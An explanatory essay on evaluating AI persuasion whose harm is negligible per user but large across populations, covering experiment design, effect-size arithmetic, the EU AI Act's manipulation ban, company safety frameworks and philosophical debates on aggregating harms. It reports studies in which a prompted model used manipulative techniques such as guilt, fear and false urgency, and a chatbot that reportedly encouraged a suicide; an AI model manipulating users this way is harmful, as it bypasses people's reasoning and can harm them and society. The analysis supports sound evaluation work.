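# Evaluating AI persuasion whose harm appears only in aggregate

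## What it means for an effect to be negligible per user and large in total

A persuasion evaluation tests how far an artificial intelligence (AI) system can change what people believe or do. Several AI developers now discuss manipulation or related risks in the documents they release with new models, and Google DeepMind has run experiments on thousands of people to measure the risk from its Gemini 3 Pro model. The result is usually a comparison of groups: people who talked to the system changed their minds somewhat more, on average, than people who did not.

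If the difference is tiny, a developer may reasonably conclude that the system has little effect on each user. But if hundreds of millions of people use the system, a shift that none of them would notice or mind could still change who wins an election or how many parents vaccinate their children. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) explain that they measure mild effects because low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to a society.

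### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any influence through communication that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. The term is neutral, so a chatbot that talks someone into seeing a doctor is persuading them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a bias. These definitions follow *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, meaning persuasion by relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It treats deception as only one kind of manipulation, because someone can play on a person's emotions without telling them anything false.

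El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites good medical evidence for exercise but also shames the client about their body. Rational persuasion can also cause harm. Good reasons might persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal when they have no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it.

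Evaluators measure a system's efficacy, which is how far it changes beliefs or behaviour when it tries to, and its propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. Akbulut and colleagues use propensity as a stand-in for the harm in the process of manipulation, and efficacy as a stand-in for the harm in its outcome. To measure propensity, they had a language model check Gemini's replies in conversations about public policy for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. When they gave Gemini a hidden goal and told it to use such techniques, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it the same kind of goal but instead told it not to deceive, 8.8% did. They found no significant difference in how well the two versions persuaded people on public policy, so the number of manipulative replies is a poor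 guide to how many people a system will persuade.

### How a standard evaluation works

Researchers first ask each participant for an opinion, such as how strongly they support a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign some participants to a conversation with the AI system and the rest to a control condition. Afterwards they ask the same question again and compare the groups' averages. People also change their answers for other reasons, such as the day's news or being asked twice, but random assignment means those reasons affect both groups alike, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the conversation.

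Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of this kind with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. About two thirds of the participants chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges while it argued for one side, and the others flipped through information cards. The researchers also tested behaviour. In the American policy studies, for instance, they invited people to sign a petition and to donate part of a $3 bonus to a non-profit that the researchers had made up.

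The choice of control changes what the result means. The cards in these studies were also one-sided, so the comparison measures how much better a chatbot persuades than a slanted text does, not how far it moves someone who would otherwise have read nothing. In the health studies, the version of Gemini without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave their control group a chat about autumn, which contains no argument about policy, so the comparison captures the whole effect of the persuasive chat.

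Suppose that 2,000 people rate a proposed tax from 0 to 100, and that researchers assign 1,000 of them to a chat and 1,000 to a control. Afterwards the control group averages 47 and the chat group 50, so the effect is three points. Whether that is a lot depends on how widely people's answers vary, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD is 30, the effect is 3 divided by 30, or 0.1 SD. Researchers like this unit because it lets them compare studies that used different scales, such as a 100-point scale and a five-point scale.

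Evaluators can also count supporters. If 46% of the control group and 50% of the chat group end up above the midpoint, the effect is four percentage points, which is the difference between the two shares. A rise from 46% to 50% means nearly 9% more supporters, not 4% more.

Now suppose that only 500 of the 1,000 people in the chat group ever opened the chat. The average still covers all 1,000, so the three-point difference is an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, including on people who never received the message. If assignment made no difference to the 500 who never opened the chat, the 500 who did must have moved by six points on average. The six-point figure is the average effect of having the conversation, while the three-point figure is closer to what a whole population would experience, because many users of a persuasive system would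 never raise the relevant topic. The two figures can differ widely even when researchers work hard to get the message to everyone assigned to it. In the eight-week field experiment that Velez and colleagues ran, 40% of the people assigned to a secretly persuasive chatbot never encountered its message.

Akbulut and colleagues report another unit, the odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who do not, and an odds ratio of 2 means that the chat doubled those odds. An odds ratio alone is not enough to calculate a total, because its effect on the number of people depends on the starting share. Doubling the odds raises a share of 1% to about 2%, or one extra person in a hundred, but it raises a share of 50% to about 67%, or 17 extra people in a hundred. The researchers also publish the underlying counts, so readers can convert the ratios into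 numbers of people.

### From one user to a population

The per-user effect is the average change in belief or behaviour that a system causes in one user. Exposure is how many people receive a persuasive message, and how often. The aggregate effect is the change across a whole population, and it depends on the per-user effect, on exposure and on how individual changes combine. In the simplest case, where one person's change has no influence on anyone else's, the arithmetic is a multiplication:

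people changed = number of users × share exposed × average effect on those exposed

If a system with 10 million users shows a message to a tenth of them and changes the minds of a net 10% of that group, it changes 100,000 minds. It would change just as many by showing the message to everyone and changing the minds of a net 1%. In both cases, the average effect across all users is one percentage point.

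AI products now have very large numbers of users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). These figures can't be added to get a total number of people, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products. OpenAI's figure may also count some people more than once, such as those with two accounts, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out.

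Use is also concentrated in a few assistants. Rijo cites an estimate by the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT received 50% and Gemini 30% of American prompts to seven AI assistants in June 2026. A change in how either one presents a subject would reach a large part of the public at once.

The number of people who discuss a given topic with an AI can't exceed its number of users, and is usually much smaller. If one in a hundred of OpenAI's weekly users discussed a particular policy with ChatGPT, that would be 12 million people. A one-percentage-point effect among them would change about 120,000 people's minds, spread across all the countries where people use ChatGPT.

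### What a small average leaves open

In an evaluation, "negligible per user" normally means only that the average effect is small. The effect on some users may still be large. If 10 million voters each rate their support for a candidate from 0 to 100 and a chatbot raises the average by one point, every voter may have moved by one point, or a small share may have moved much more while the rest didn't move.

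| What the chatbot did | Voters who moved | Distance each moved | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudged everyone | 10,000,000 | 1 point | +1 |
| Converted a few | 100,000 | 100 points | +1 |
| Converted people in both directions | 500,000 towards the candidate, 400,000 away | 100 points | +1 |

If the chatbot nudged everyone, it is fair to call the effect on each person negligible. If it converted 100,000 people, it reversed the opinion of one voter in 100 and left the rest unchanged. If it converted people in both directions, 900,000 voters changed sides. In either case of conversion, the effect on the voters who changed sides is large, and it is wrong to call it negligible for them even though the average is correct.

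Experiments cannot easily tell nudges from conversions, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the conversation. Someone who moved from 30 to 70 on a belief scale after a chat might have moved anyway. Researchers can, however, compare how many people in each group made large jumps, as well as comparing the averages. Akbulut and colleagues partly do this by counting participants as having flipped in belief if they crossed the midpoint of the scale towards the side the model argued for. But this count includes a move from 49 to 51 and excludes one from 5 to 45, so it does not separate nudges from conversions.

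A person cannot cast one percent of a vote, so a small effect on every voter has to mean a small change in how each is likely to vote. If each of 10 million people becomes one percentage point more likely to vote for a candidate, the candidate can expect 100,000 more votes, but nobody could say afterwards whose votes those were. It is not obvious whether an evaluator should describe this as a trivial effect on everyone, which is how it looks before the election, or as a decisive effect on 100,000 unidentifiable people, which is how it looks afterwards.

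The size of a change also doesn't determine the size of the harm. A person whose vote a chatbot has reversed may be no worse off for it, while someone who becomes slightly less sure about a vaccine may put off an appointment and fall seriously ill. El-Sayed and colleagues also warn that long interactions allow persuasion "in small and sometimes unnoticeable increments", so an effect that is negligible in one conversation may not be negligible for a user who has hundreds.

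### Four structures of aggregate harm

A small average effect per user can accompany large total harm in at least four ways. The examples are hypothetical unless a source is cited.

Small harms to many people can add up to a large one. If a chatbot steers 100 million users towards a slightly worse savings product that costs each of them $2 a year, they lose $200 million a year in total. Every user loses something, and multiplication gives the right total, provided that it makes sense to add up losses to different people.

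A threshold outcome is a result that changes only when a total crosses a line, and small shifts can change it. Suppose a candidate leads by 150,000 votes out of 10 million and a chatbot causes 100,000 of that candidate's supporters to switch to the only rival. Each switch subtracts a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the margin moves by 200,000 and the rival wins. With a lead of 250,000, the same chatbot would not have changed the winner. The harm does not grow in proportion to the per-user effect, and even an evaluator who knows that effect exactly cannot say how much harm it will do without knowing how close the election is. Velez and colleagues call the shift they found, about one percentage point, modest but say it could matter in a close election.

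A low average effect can hide rare, severe harm. If a chatbot persuades one user in 100,000 to stop taking a medicine they need, the average effect is 0.001 percentage points, which no evaluator would report as a finding. Among 100 million users, it is 1,000 people. An experiment with 10,000 participants would miss the problem about nine times in ten because it would include no one affected. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. Averaging across users makes even harm this severe look small.

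Damage to something shared is the strangest of the four because there may be no harmed user. Suppose that millions of people ask one chatbot about a difficult public question, and each gets a sensible answer, better than they would have found alone. If they all get the same answer, people may bring fewer competing arguments to public debate, and mistakes in that answer may go unchallenged for longer. The debate could therefore get worse even though the harms to individual users sum to zero. To detect this, an evaluator would have to study the debate itself, for instance by measuring the variety of arguments in circulation. A larger experiment on individuals would not detect it.

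### The question and five answers to it

A system's persuasive effect may be large for a population even when it is negligible for the average user. Should an evaluation count such an effect as a harm? If so, how should evaluators measure it, and how large must it be before they act? There are five main positions. Four are about what ought to count and one is about the facts, so a person can consistently hold more than one.

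- Only substantial effects on a person should count, and an evaluation should set aside influence too weak to matter to anyone it reaches.
- Small effects should be added up, because many acts can together produce a serious harm even when none of them makes a noticeable difference alone.
- The harm falls on a group, which has interests of its own that are more than the sum of its members' interests.
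- The method of influence is what an evaluation should judge, so that manipulation counts against a system whether or not it changes many minds.
- The total effect is small as well, because political persuasion rarely moves many people outside an experiment and there may be no large aggregate harm to explain.

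## The view that only substantial effects on a person should count

On this view, an evaluator should ask how much a system changes what each person who talks to it thinks or does. If the change is too small to matter to that person, it should not count against the system, however many people are affected. Proponents can accept that small shifts sometimes change an election. They argue that a rule against influence must be one that a developer can follow and a court can apply.

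A rule that counts only substantial effects on a person usually protects someone who could complain. If a chatbot makes each of 10 million voters one percentage point more likely to choose a candidate, none of them could show a court that the chatbot had changed their vote.

The cause of an aggregate effect is also hard to prove. An election has no control group, so a regulator who blamed a chatbot for a one-point swing would have to rule out the news, the economy and the rival campaign. A large effect on one person is easier to trace. For example, a transcript may show the chatbot lying about an investment, and bank records may show that the person transferred money the same afternoon.

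Even with better measurement, it would still be difficult to separate manipulation from lawful persuasion. Newspapers, charities and health campaigns also move many people by small amounts. If a small shift across a large audience were enough to count as harm, every successful campaign would qualify, and officials would have to pick out the objectionable ones by deciding which opinions the public ought to hold. They can avoid that by asking only whether someone's ability to decide was seriously impaired.

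### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

European law comes close to this view. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain kinds of manipulative AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
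- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort the behaviour of a person or a group materially, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

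There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, treats this as a fifth condition. The manipulation need not be intentional, since a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data.

The Commission takes materially distorting someone's behaviour to mean having a substantial impact on it rather than a minor influence. It reads "appreciably impairing" as substantially reducing someone's ability to make informed and autonomous decisions, which goes beyond "minor or negligible impacts". It reads the bans narrowly because violations interfere the most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also places lawful persuasion outside the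 ban, meaning influence that is open about its aims, gives people accurate information and leaves them able to judge for themselves.

An authority could enforce the ban against a system without identifying a victim. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, whether or not the system affected them, and the harm need not have happened yet. Authorities normally consider how the technique would affect an "average" individual in the group that the system targets. The Commission borrows this test from consumer law, where it is explicitly not statistical, so nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of consumers was misled.

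The legal question is whether the technique could seriously impair the judgement of an "average", or typical, individual, which is different from its average effect in an experiment. Where manipulation is highly personalised, the Commission allows authorities to examine its effect on specific individuals instead, so a low average effect does not clear a system that badly misleads a few people.

### Whether aggregate harm comes back in

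The Commission states that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". It then lists what makes harm significant, including cumulative effects and whether the harm "impacts a large number of people". This list, like the Act's references to significant harm, to groups and to harm that accumulates, could suggest that small losses count if enough people suffer them. The most natural way to reconcile the list with the Commission's earlier statement is that a large number of victims can make a serious harm worse but cannot turn trivial losses into a serious harm. The ban would then not cover the chatbot that costs 100 million savers $2 a year each.

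A court might disagree with the guidelines, which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The requirement that each individual effect be significant comes from the Commission, whereas the Act itself refers to significant harm to a "group of persons". A judge could reasonably conclude that a group has suffered significant harm if its members have lost $200 million between them.

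The European Parliament added groups to the text during the negotiations to prevent discriminatory effects, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Act mentions groups both among those whose behaviour the system distorts and among those who suffer the harm, and these need not be the same people. When discussing a neighbouring ban, on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, the Commission gives the example of a chatbot that feeds misinformation or hate speech to vulnerable groups and so leads to violence against others. The Commission wants authorities to count harm to people who never used the system.

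In the earlier example of an election with 10 million voters, a chatbot causes 100,000 of the leading candidate's supporters to switch, so the rival wins. The rival then ends a medical programme, and some patients die. The harm to the patients is clearly significant. If the chatbot changed those votes by deceiving 100,000 people about where the candidates stood, it may also have materially distorted their behaviour. If it instead made each of the candidate's roughly five million supporters two percentage points more likely to switch, the same number of votes would change and the same patients would die. But the ban would not apply on the Commission's reading, because the chatbot would not have substantially reduced any voter's ability to decide.

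Scale therefore counts in the legal assessment of harm, but only after weak influence has been excluded. Even the deception case would be difficult to win. The Commission asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and a developer could argue that it had no way to predict what a new government would do. The Commission lists the main kinds of harm as physical, psychological, financial and economic, and mentions wider harm to society only as something that may compound them. An unfairly won election is not in itself any of these. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly observes that political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm.

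The Act mentions accumulated harm in *Recital 29*, which refers to "harms that may be accumulated over time". A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose and has no binding force of its own. The phrase follows a sentence about exploiting vulnerable people, so it may have been meant only for the ban on that practice, but the European Commission also cites the recital when it lists cumulative effects as relevant to manipulation. The Commission notes that psychological harm in particular can build up unnoticed, and gives the example of a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent.

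Accumulation over time most naturally means that the same people are affected repeatedly. This fits El-Sayed and colleagues' worry that a long relationship with a chatbot can change someone in steps too small to notice. It does not obviously fit a chatbot that nudges ten million strangers once each. On this reading, a hundred small pushes may count if they all affect one user, but not if they are spread across a hundred users.

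The ban covers rare but severe harm much more readily. The Commission describes a well-being chatbot that encourages excessive exercise without rest or water. If the provider could expect certain users to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and did nothing to prevent it, the ban applies even if most users are unharmed. An evaluation designed around this law would therefore have to look for the few people whom a system seriously harms, because a small average effect would not rule out such cases.

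### Amendments and reviews since 2025

No change since then has widened the ban to cover weak influence on many people. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) reviewed the list of prohibited practices in May 2026. Most member states present at the consultation saw no need to change the list, largely because they had little experience applying it. The Commission also considered suggestions from the public, including a ban on AI-generated personas in political messaging, but concluded that using such personas did not appear to meet the threshold for prohibition.

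Two months later the EU amended Article 5, but for another purpose. According to the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendment responds to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

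Enforcement has not clarified much either. A year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote in the opening article of its series that it knew of no enforcement action under any of them. According to the Commission's review, the enforcement rules apply from 2 August 2026.

### What the companies' frameworks require

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. Google calls this level exploratory and expects that it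 may change substantially.

This definition combines a strong effect with a large total harm. "Substantially" could describe a change across a whole population, but the definition refers to what happens "over the course of interactions with the model", which suggests a change in the people who talk to it. If that is right, a model that changed each of a billion people very slightly would not reach the level, whatever the consequences.

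The order in which Google assesses risk has a similar result. Google tests a model's capabilities first, and considers the model acceptable with respect to these risks if it reaches none of the levels. It examines the risk that remains after safeguards, and the scope of the deployment, only if the model reaches a level. It considers scope because small private releases may be much less risky than large public ones. The number of users can therefore make Google more cautious about a strongly manipulative model, but does not affect whether Google classifies the model as strongly manipulative. The AI Act treats scale similarly.

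Google has also introduced a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. The tier covers weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that might escape human control, but so far not manipulation. The company's security recommendation suggests that manipulation worries it less than other risks because it expects the harm to develop more slowly and thinks society can defend itself. Slowness is less reassuring when the effect is small and widespread, because people may not notice they have anything to defend against.

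In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk when it revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles the most serious dangers. It said persuasion did not fit the new criteria. The framework now concerned severe harm, which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company said it would instead address persuasion through measures including rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

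OpenAI's exclusion differs in kind from Google's. OpenAI defines severe harm by its total, with no minimum for each person, so a billion losses of a few hundred dollars each would be large enough. Political influence is hard to fit into this definition because a changed election result is neither a death nor a sum of money. The framework also required that the harm be immediate once it occurred or impossible to remedy, and a gradual shift in public opinion is rarely immediate and can arguably be remedied. OpenAI's decision therefore does not directly support the idea that only substantial effects on a person count, though in practice it leaves small political effects outside the framework.

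### Philosophers who refuse to add

Laws and company policies might ignore small effects merely because such effects are difficult to handle. Some philosophers think there is a deeper reason to ignore them. They object to interpersonal aggregation, adding up benefits or harms to different people to decide what matters more.

John Taurek gave the most radical version in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his example, one person needs a whole dose of a drug to survive, and five others need a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five. Taurek replied that nobody suffers five deaths. Each of the six stands to lose one life, and he would toss a coin to give them all an equal chance. By the same argument, any number of people with mild headaches do not add up to someone with a migraine, and no one in the savings example has lost $200 million.

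Few people accept Taurek's conclusion about lives, but many are drawn to something like it when the harms on one side are trivial. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) describes a man, Jones, who is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers could free him at once by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, or wait an hour until it ends. Scanlon thinks they must act at once, however many people are watching. On Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may object only on their own behalf. Each viewer can therefore complain only of missing fifteen minutes of football, which is a much weaker complaint than Jones's, and the viewers cannot add their complaints together to outweigh his.

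Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) proposed a compromise now usually called limited aggregation. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. Claims can be added together only if each is strong enough to be relevant when compared with the strongest competing claim. Voorhoeve counts a claim as relevant if the person who holds it could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. Enough lost legs could therefore outweigh a death, because a person may refuse to give up a leg to save a stranger's life. No number of headaches could outweigh a death, because it is wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

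Voorhoeve's account supports part of this view. Suppose a chatbot kept some people alive with its medical advice and made millions of others slightly too fond of one brand of coffee. On his account, the effect on coffee preferences could never justify withdrawing the chatbot if the people it kept alive had no alternative.

But whether a claim is relevant depends on what is at stake for the other side. A headache is irrelevant when weighed against a life but relevant when weighed against another headache. Making a chatbot less manipulative will often burden other people only slightly, perhaps with a duller conversation or a small loss of profit. If the claims on both sides are minor, limited aggregation allows all of them to be added up, and the side with the larger total can prevail. Scanlon also allows numbers to break ties between people with equally strong claims. Limited aggregation is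 therefore a poor basis for a fixed rule that small effects never count. Taurek's view would support such a rule, but it also implies that it is no worse for five people to die than for one.

### Two replies

Alastair Norcross rejects even the compromise. *Comparing Harms* (1997) defends the conclusion that preventing enough headaches could be worth a human life. The paper argues that it would be worse for some large number of people to be badly maimed than for one person to die, worse still for a much larger number to suffer a slightly lesser injury, and so on down to mild headaches. If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, then enough headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who disagrees must either find a step where no number of slightly smaller injuries would be worse, which is hard to do without being arbitrary, or deny that the comparisons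 carry over.

Voorhoeve can deny that they carry over, because on that account the relevance of a claim depends on which claims it competes with. The drawback is that the right choice between two options may change when someone adds a third. Norcross also argues that ordinary policy already trades lives for convenience. A lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people oppose it because it would cause many small delays. A critic can answer that the same drivers bear the risk and enjoy the convenience, whereas the viewers of the football match get all the enjoyment and Jones bears all the harm. Even if Norcross is right that trivial harms can add up to something grave, the argument gives an evaluator no way to tell how many are needed.

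The other reply accepts everything that Scanlon and Voorhoeve claim. Their arguments concern people with trivial complaints, but the main victims of mass persuasion often have serious ones. If a chatbot makes many voters slightly more likely to switch sides, and the government they elect ends a medical programme, each voter has little to complain about, but a patient who dies because the programme ended has as strong a complaint as anyone could have. Counting that death does not require adding up trivial harms, because the small shifts in voters are causes of the harm rather than the harm itself.

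A defender of the view might respond that no patient faces much risk, since one chatbot is unlikely to decide an election whose winner then ends the programme. Philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about whether to judge a policy by the small risk to each person beforehand or by the grave harm that somebody eventually suffers. If the policy is judged by the risk beforehand, the patient's complaint is much weaker.

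Elections raise a further problem, because there are usually grave claims on both sides. The rival who ends the medical programme might also avoid a war. To call the changed result a harm, an evaluator would have to judge the candidates' policies, which is the kind of political judgement that a rule about substantial impairment was supposed to avoid. An evaluator could still object to how the chatbot won the votes, but that would be an objection to its methods. Vaccination is a simpler case. If a chatbot makes millions of parents slightly more hesitant and measles spreads to babies too young for the vaccine, the babies have grave claims and no one on the other side has a comparable one.

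## The view that small effects should be added up

An evaluator can blame a chatbot for a measles outbreak without believing that the parents it made hesitant about vaccines have strong complaints. Some philosophers go further and think that a small effect on one person still counts when millions of others feel it too, and that the sum is what matters. Their debate is about contributory harm, which many acts produce together although none seems to make a noticeable difference alone.

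Adding up small effects can mean adding up small harms, such as the savers' losses of $2 a year, or adding up small causes of a large harm, such as slight changes in how millions of people vote. Limited aggregation restricts only adding up harms.

### Bandits and torturers

Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. Each bandit eats one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 baked beans. The next week the bandits have qualms about doing this again, so each takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean.

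Glover rejects the claim with a principle of divisibility. When many people's acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, even if no victim could notice that fraction. A bandit who takes one bean from each of 100 plates has still taken 100 beans, which is a whole lunch. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's notes for an ethics course, explains that Glover has in mind outcomes that get worse by degrees, such as pollution. An election is a threshold outcome, which changes only if enough votes change. The principle therefore suits the chatbot that costs savers $2 each better than one that influences voters.

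In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Every day each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method. Each presses a button that turns the switch once for every victim, so the victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks each acts just as wrongly as before.

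Parfit offers two explanations for why the torturers act wrongly. The first is that each torturer adds slightly to the suffering of a thousand people, which adds up to a great deal of suffering. This assumes that a pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, which Parfit believes and many people deny. The second is that the torturers together inflict severe pain, and each acts wrongly by taking part, even if none of them harms anyone alone. Parfit preferred the second explanation in 1984 because it was less controversial, but had given it up by the time of *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft which says that "we never need to appeal" to the effects of what people do together.

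In a variant of the story, only one torturer comes to work one morning. Each victim is already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, about as bad as after 500 turns of the switch. The torturer presses the button once and makes a thousand people's pain imperceptibly worse. Nobody else is involved, so if the act is wrong, the explanation cannot be that the torturer takes part in what a group does. Parfit is inclined to think that the Single Torturer acts wrongly, but knows many people who disagree.

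A single company with a popular chatbot resembles the Single Torturer more than it resembles any of the bandits. With one action, it slightly affects millions of people who are already under many other influences. But the Single Torturer's thousand tiny increases in pain never combine into anything noticeable, whereas small effects on voters can, because votes are counted together. The Single Torturer also presses the button only once. A chatbot that nudges the same user every day is more like a torturer in the old days, who turns one victim's switch a thousand times, and hardly anyone thinks that is harmless. People who would excuse the Single Torturer can therefore still object to many kinds of mass persuasion.

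Adding up effects means counting the difference each contributor makes, rather than dividing the total harm equally among them. Parfit shows why with a rescue. Four people are on their way to save a hundred trapped miners, and four are enough. A fifth person could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other lives. If the five rescuers shared the credit equally, the fifth would be credited with 20 lives for joining, which is more than ten. But the miners will survive anyway, so joining would save nobody and ten people would die. Parfit concludes that people should compare what will happen if they act with what will happen if they don't. For a developer, the relevant figure is the difference its system makes, which could be larger or smaller than its market share.

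### Hidden triggers

Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that an act can have a significant expected effect even if it almost never makes a difference. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases don't affect the order, but a shopper who doesn't know how many chickens have sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore that a farm raises one more. If the butcher ordered 100 at a time, the chance would be four times smaller and the order four times larger, so the expected effect would be the same.

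Kagan then corrects a detail: a purchase changes the butcher's order only if the day's total is a multiple of 25, whatever the shopper's place in the queue. If shoppers buy 67 chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and would still have ordered two if any one shopper had stayed at home, including the one who bought the fiftieth chicken. If they buy exactly 50, the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any one of the 50 shoppers had stayed at home. A shopper with no information about the total should think there is a 1 in 25 chance that it is a multiple of 25, so the expected effect is still one chicken.

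If *n* people act and together cause a harm *B*, Kagan puts the expected harm of each act at about *B*/*n*. This resembles the equal shares that Parfit rejects, but Kagan derives it from the difference each act might make. The result holds only when nobody knows which act will trigger the harm. Kagan accepts that a shopper who knew that exactly 66 other chickens would sell could buy the 67th without harming any.

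Parfit had applied similar reasoning to voting. He cites an estimate that a voter in a large marginal state had about a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, at a time when there were about 200 million Americans. If the better candidate's victory was worth $100 to the average American, the expected benefit of voting for that candidate was $100 × 200 million ÷ 100 million, or $200. Parfit thinks it is reasonable to ignore a tiny chance when little is at stake, but not when it affects a huge number of people or when people take it repeatedly. If engineers ignored a one-in-a-million daily risk of catastrophe from each part of a nuclear reactor, there would soon be a catastrophe, because there are many parts, reactors and days.

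Kagan's argument fits the vaccine example well. Most delayed vaccinations lead to no infections, but occasionally one starts a chain of infections that reaches many children. An evaluator who cannot tell which delays will start a chain can reasonably hold a chatbot responsible for the average harm of a delay each time it causes one.

### Harms that may have no trigger

A trigger is harder to find in the torture case, where no turn of the switch seems to change how the victim feels. Kagan argues that there must be one. When asked about pain, the victim says "no" with every switch off and "yes" with all thousand on. If each state felt exactly like the one before it, the victim would still say "no" at the end. The answer changes, so at least one switch must change how the victim feels. Nobody knows which one, so anyone who turns a switch risks causing real pain.

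Julia Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that Kagan might be assuming that a series of steps that each change nothing cannot add up to a change. But this is the ancient paradox of the heap, and similar reasoning would prove that losing a single hair can make someone bald. Kagan cannot simply assume a solution to a paradox that philosophers still dispute. Nefsky adds that Kagan might instead be relying on what the victim says about the pain. The victim's answer must change at some point, but people can misjudge their own sensations, so a different answer doesn't prove a different pain.

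The objection has little force for elections, where the law sets the threshold for winning, or for epidemics, where one infection leads to another. It matters more for damage to public debate. If millions of people get the same answer from one chatbot and competing arguments slowly disappear, there may be no single conversation that made the debate worse, just as there seems to be no single hair whose loss makes someone bald.

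Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, explains that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, and so does not conclude that each contribution is harmless or pointless. In Nefsky's main example, adapted from Parfit, ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will distribute the water equally among ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man an extra drop, too little to feel. Nefsky thinks that pouring it in can still help, because the men might stay thirsty partly for lack of such contributions. Once there is no danger of that, another pint is superfluous. On this account, one more conversation that repeats the chatbot's standard answer could help to narrow public debate, provided that the debate has not already become as narrow as it will get.

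In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo accepts Nefsky's criticism of Kagan but finds this alternative unsatisfying. If the men will suffer exactly as much whether or not someone adds a pint, it is unclear why that person should bother.

Barnett's *No Free Lunch* argues that tiny contributions can make a difference, without using the paradox of the heap. Imagine 10,000 equally thirsty travellers on a staircase of 10,000 steps. The flask on the first step holds one drop of water, the flask on the second holds two, and so on up to 10,000 drops, which make a pint. The traveller at the bottom suggests that everyone else move down a step while she goes to the top. Each of the others loses one drop. If a single drop can never affect anyone's suffering, they are no worse off, while she gains almost a pint, so total suffering must fall. But there is still one traveller on each step, and they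 all feel thirst in the same way, so total suffering has not changed. After 10,000 such moves, they would all be back where they started, even though each move was supposed to reduce suffering. Barnett concludes that a single drop can make a difference to suffering.

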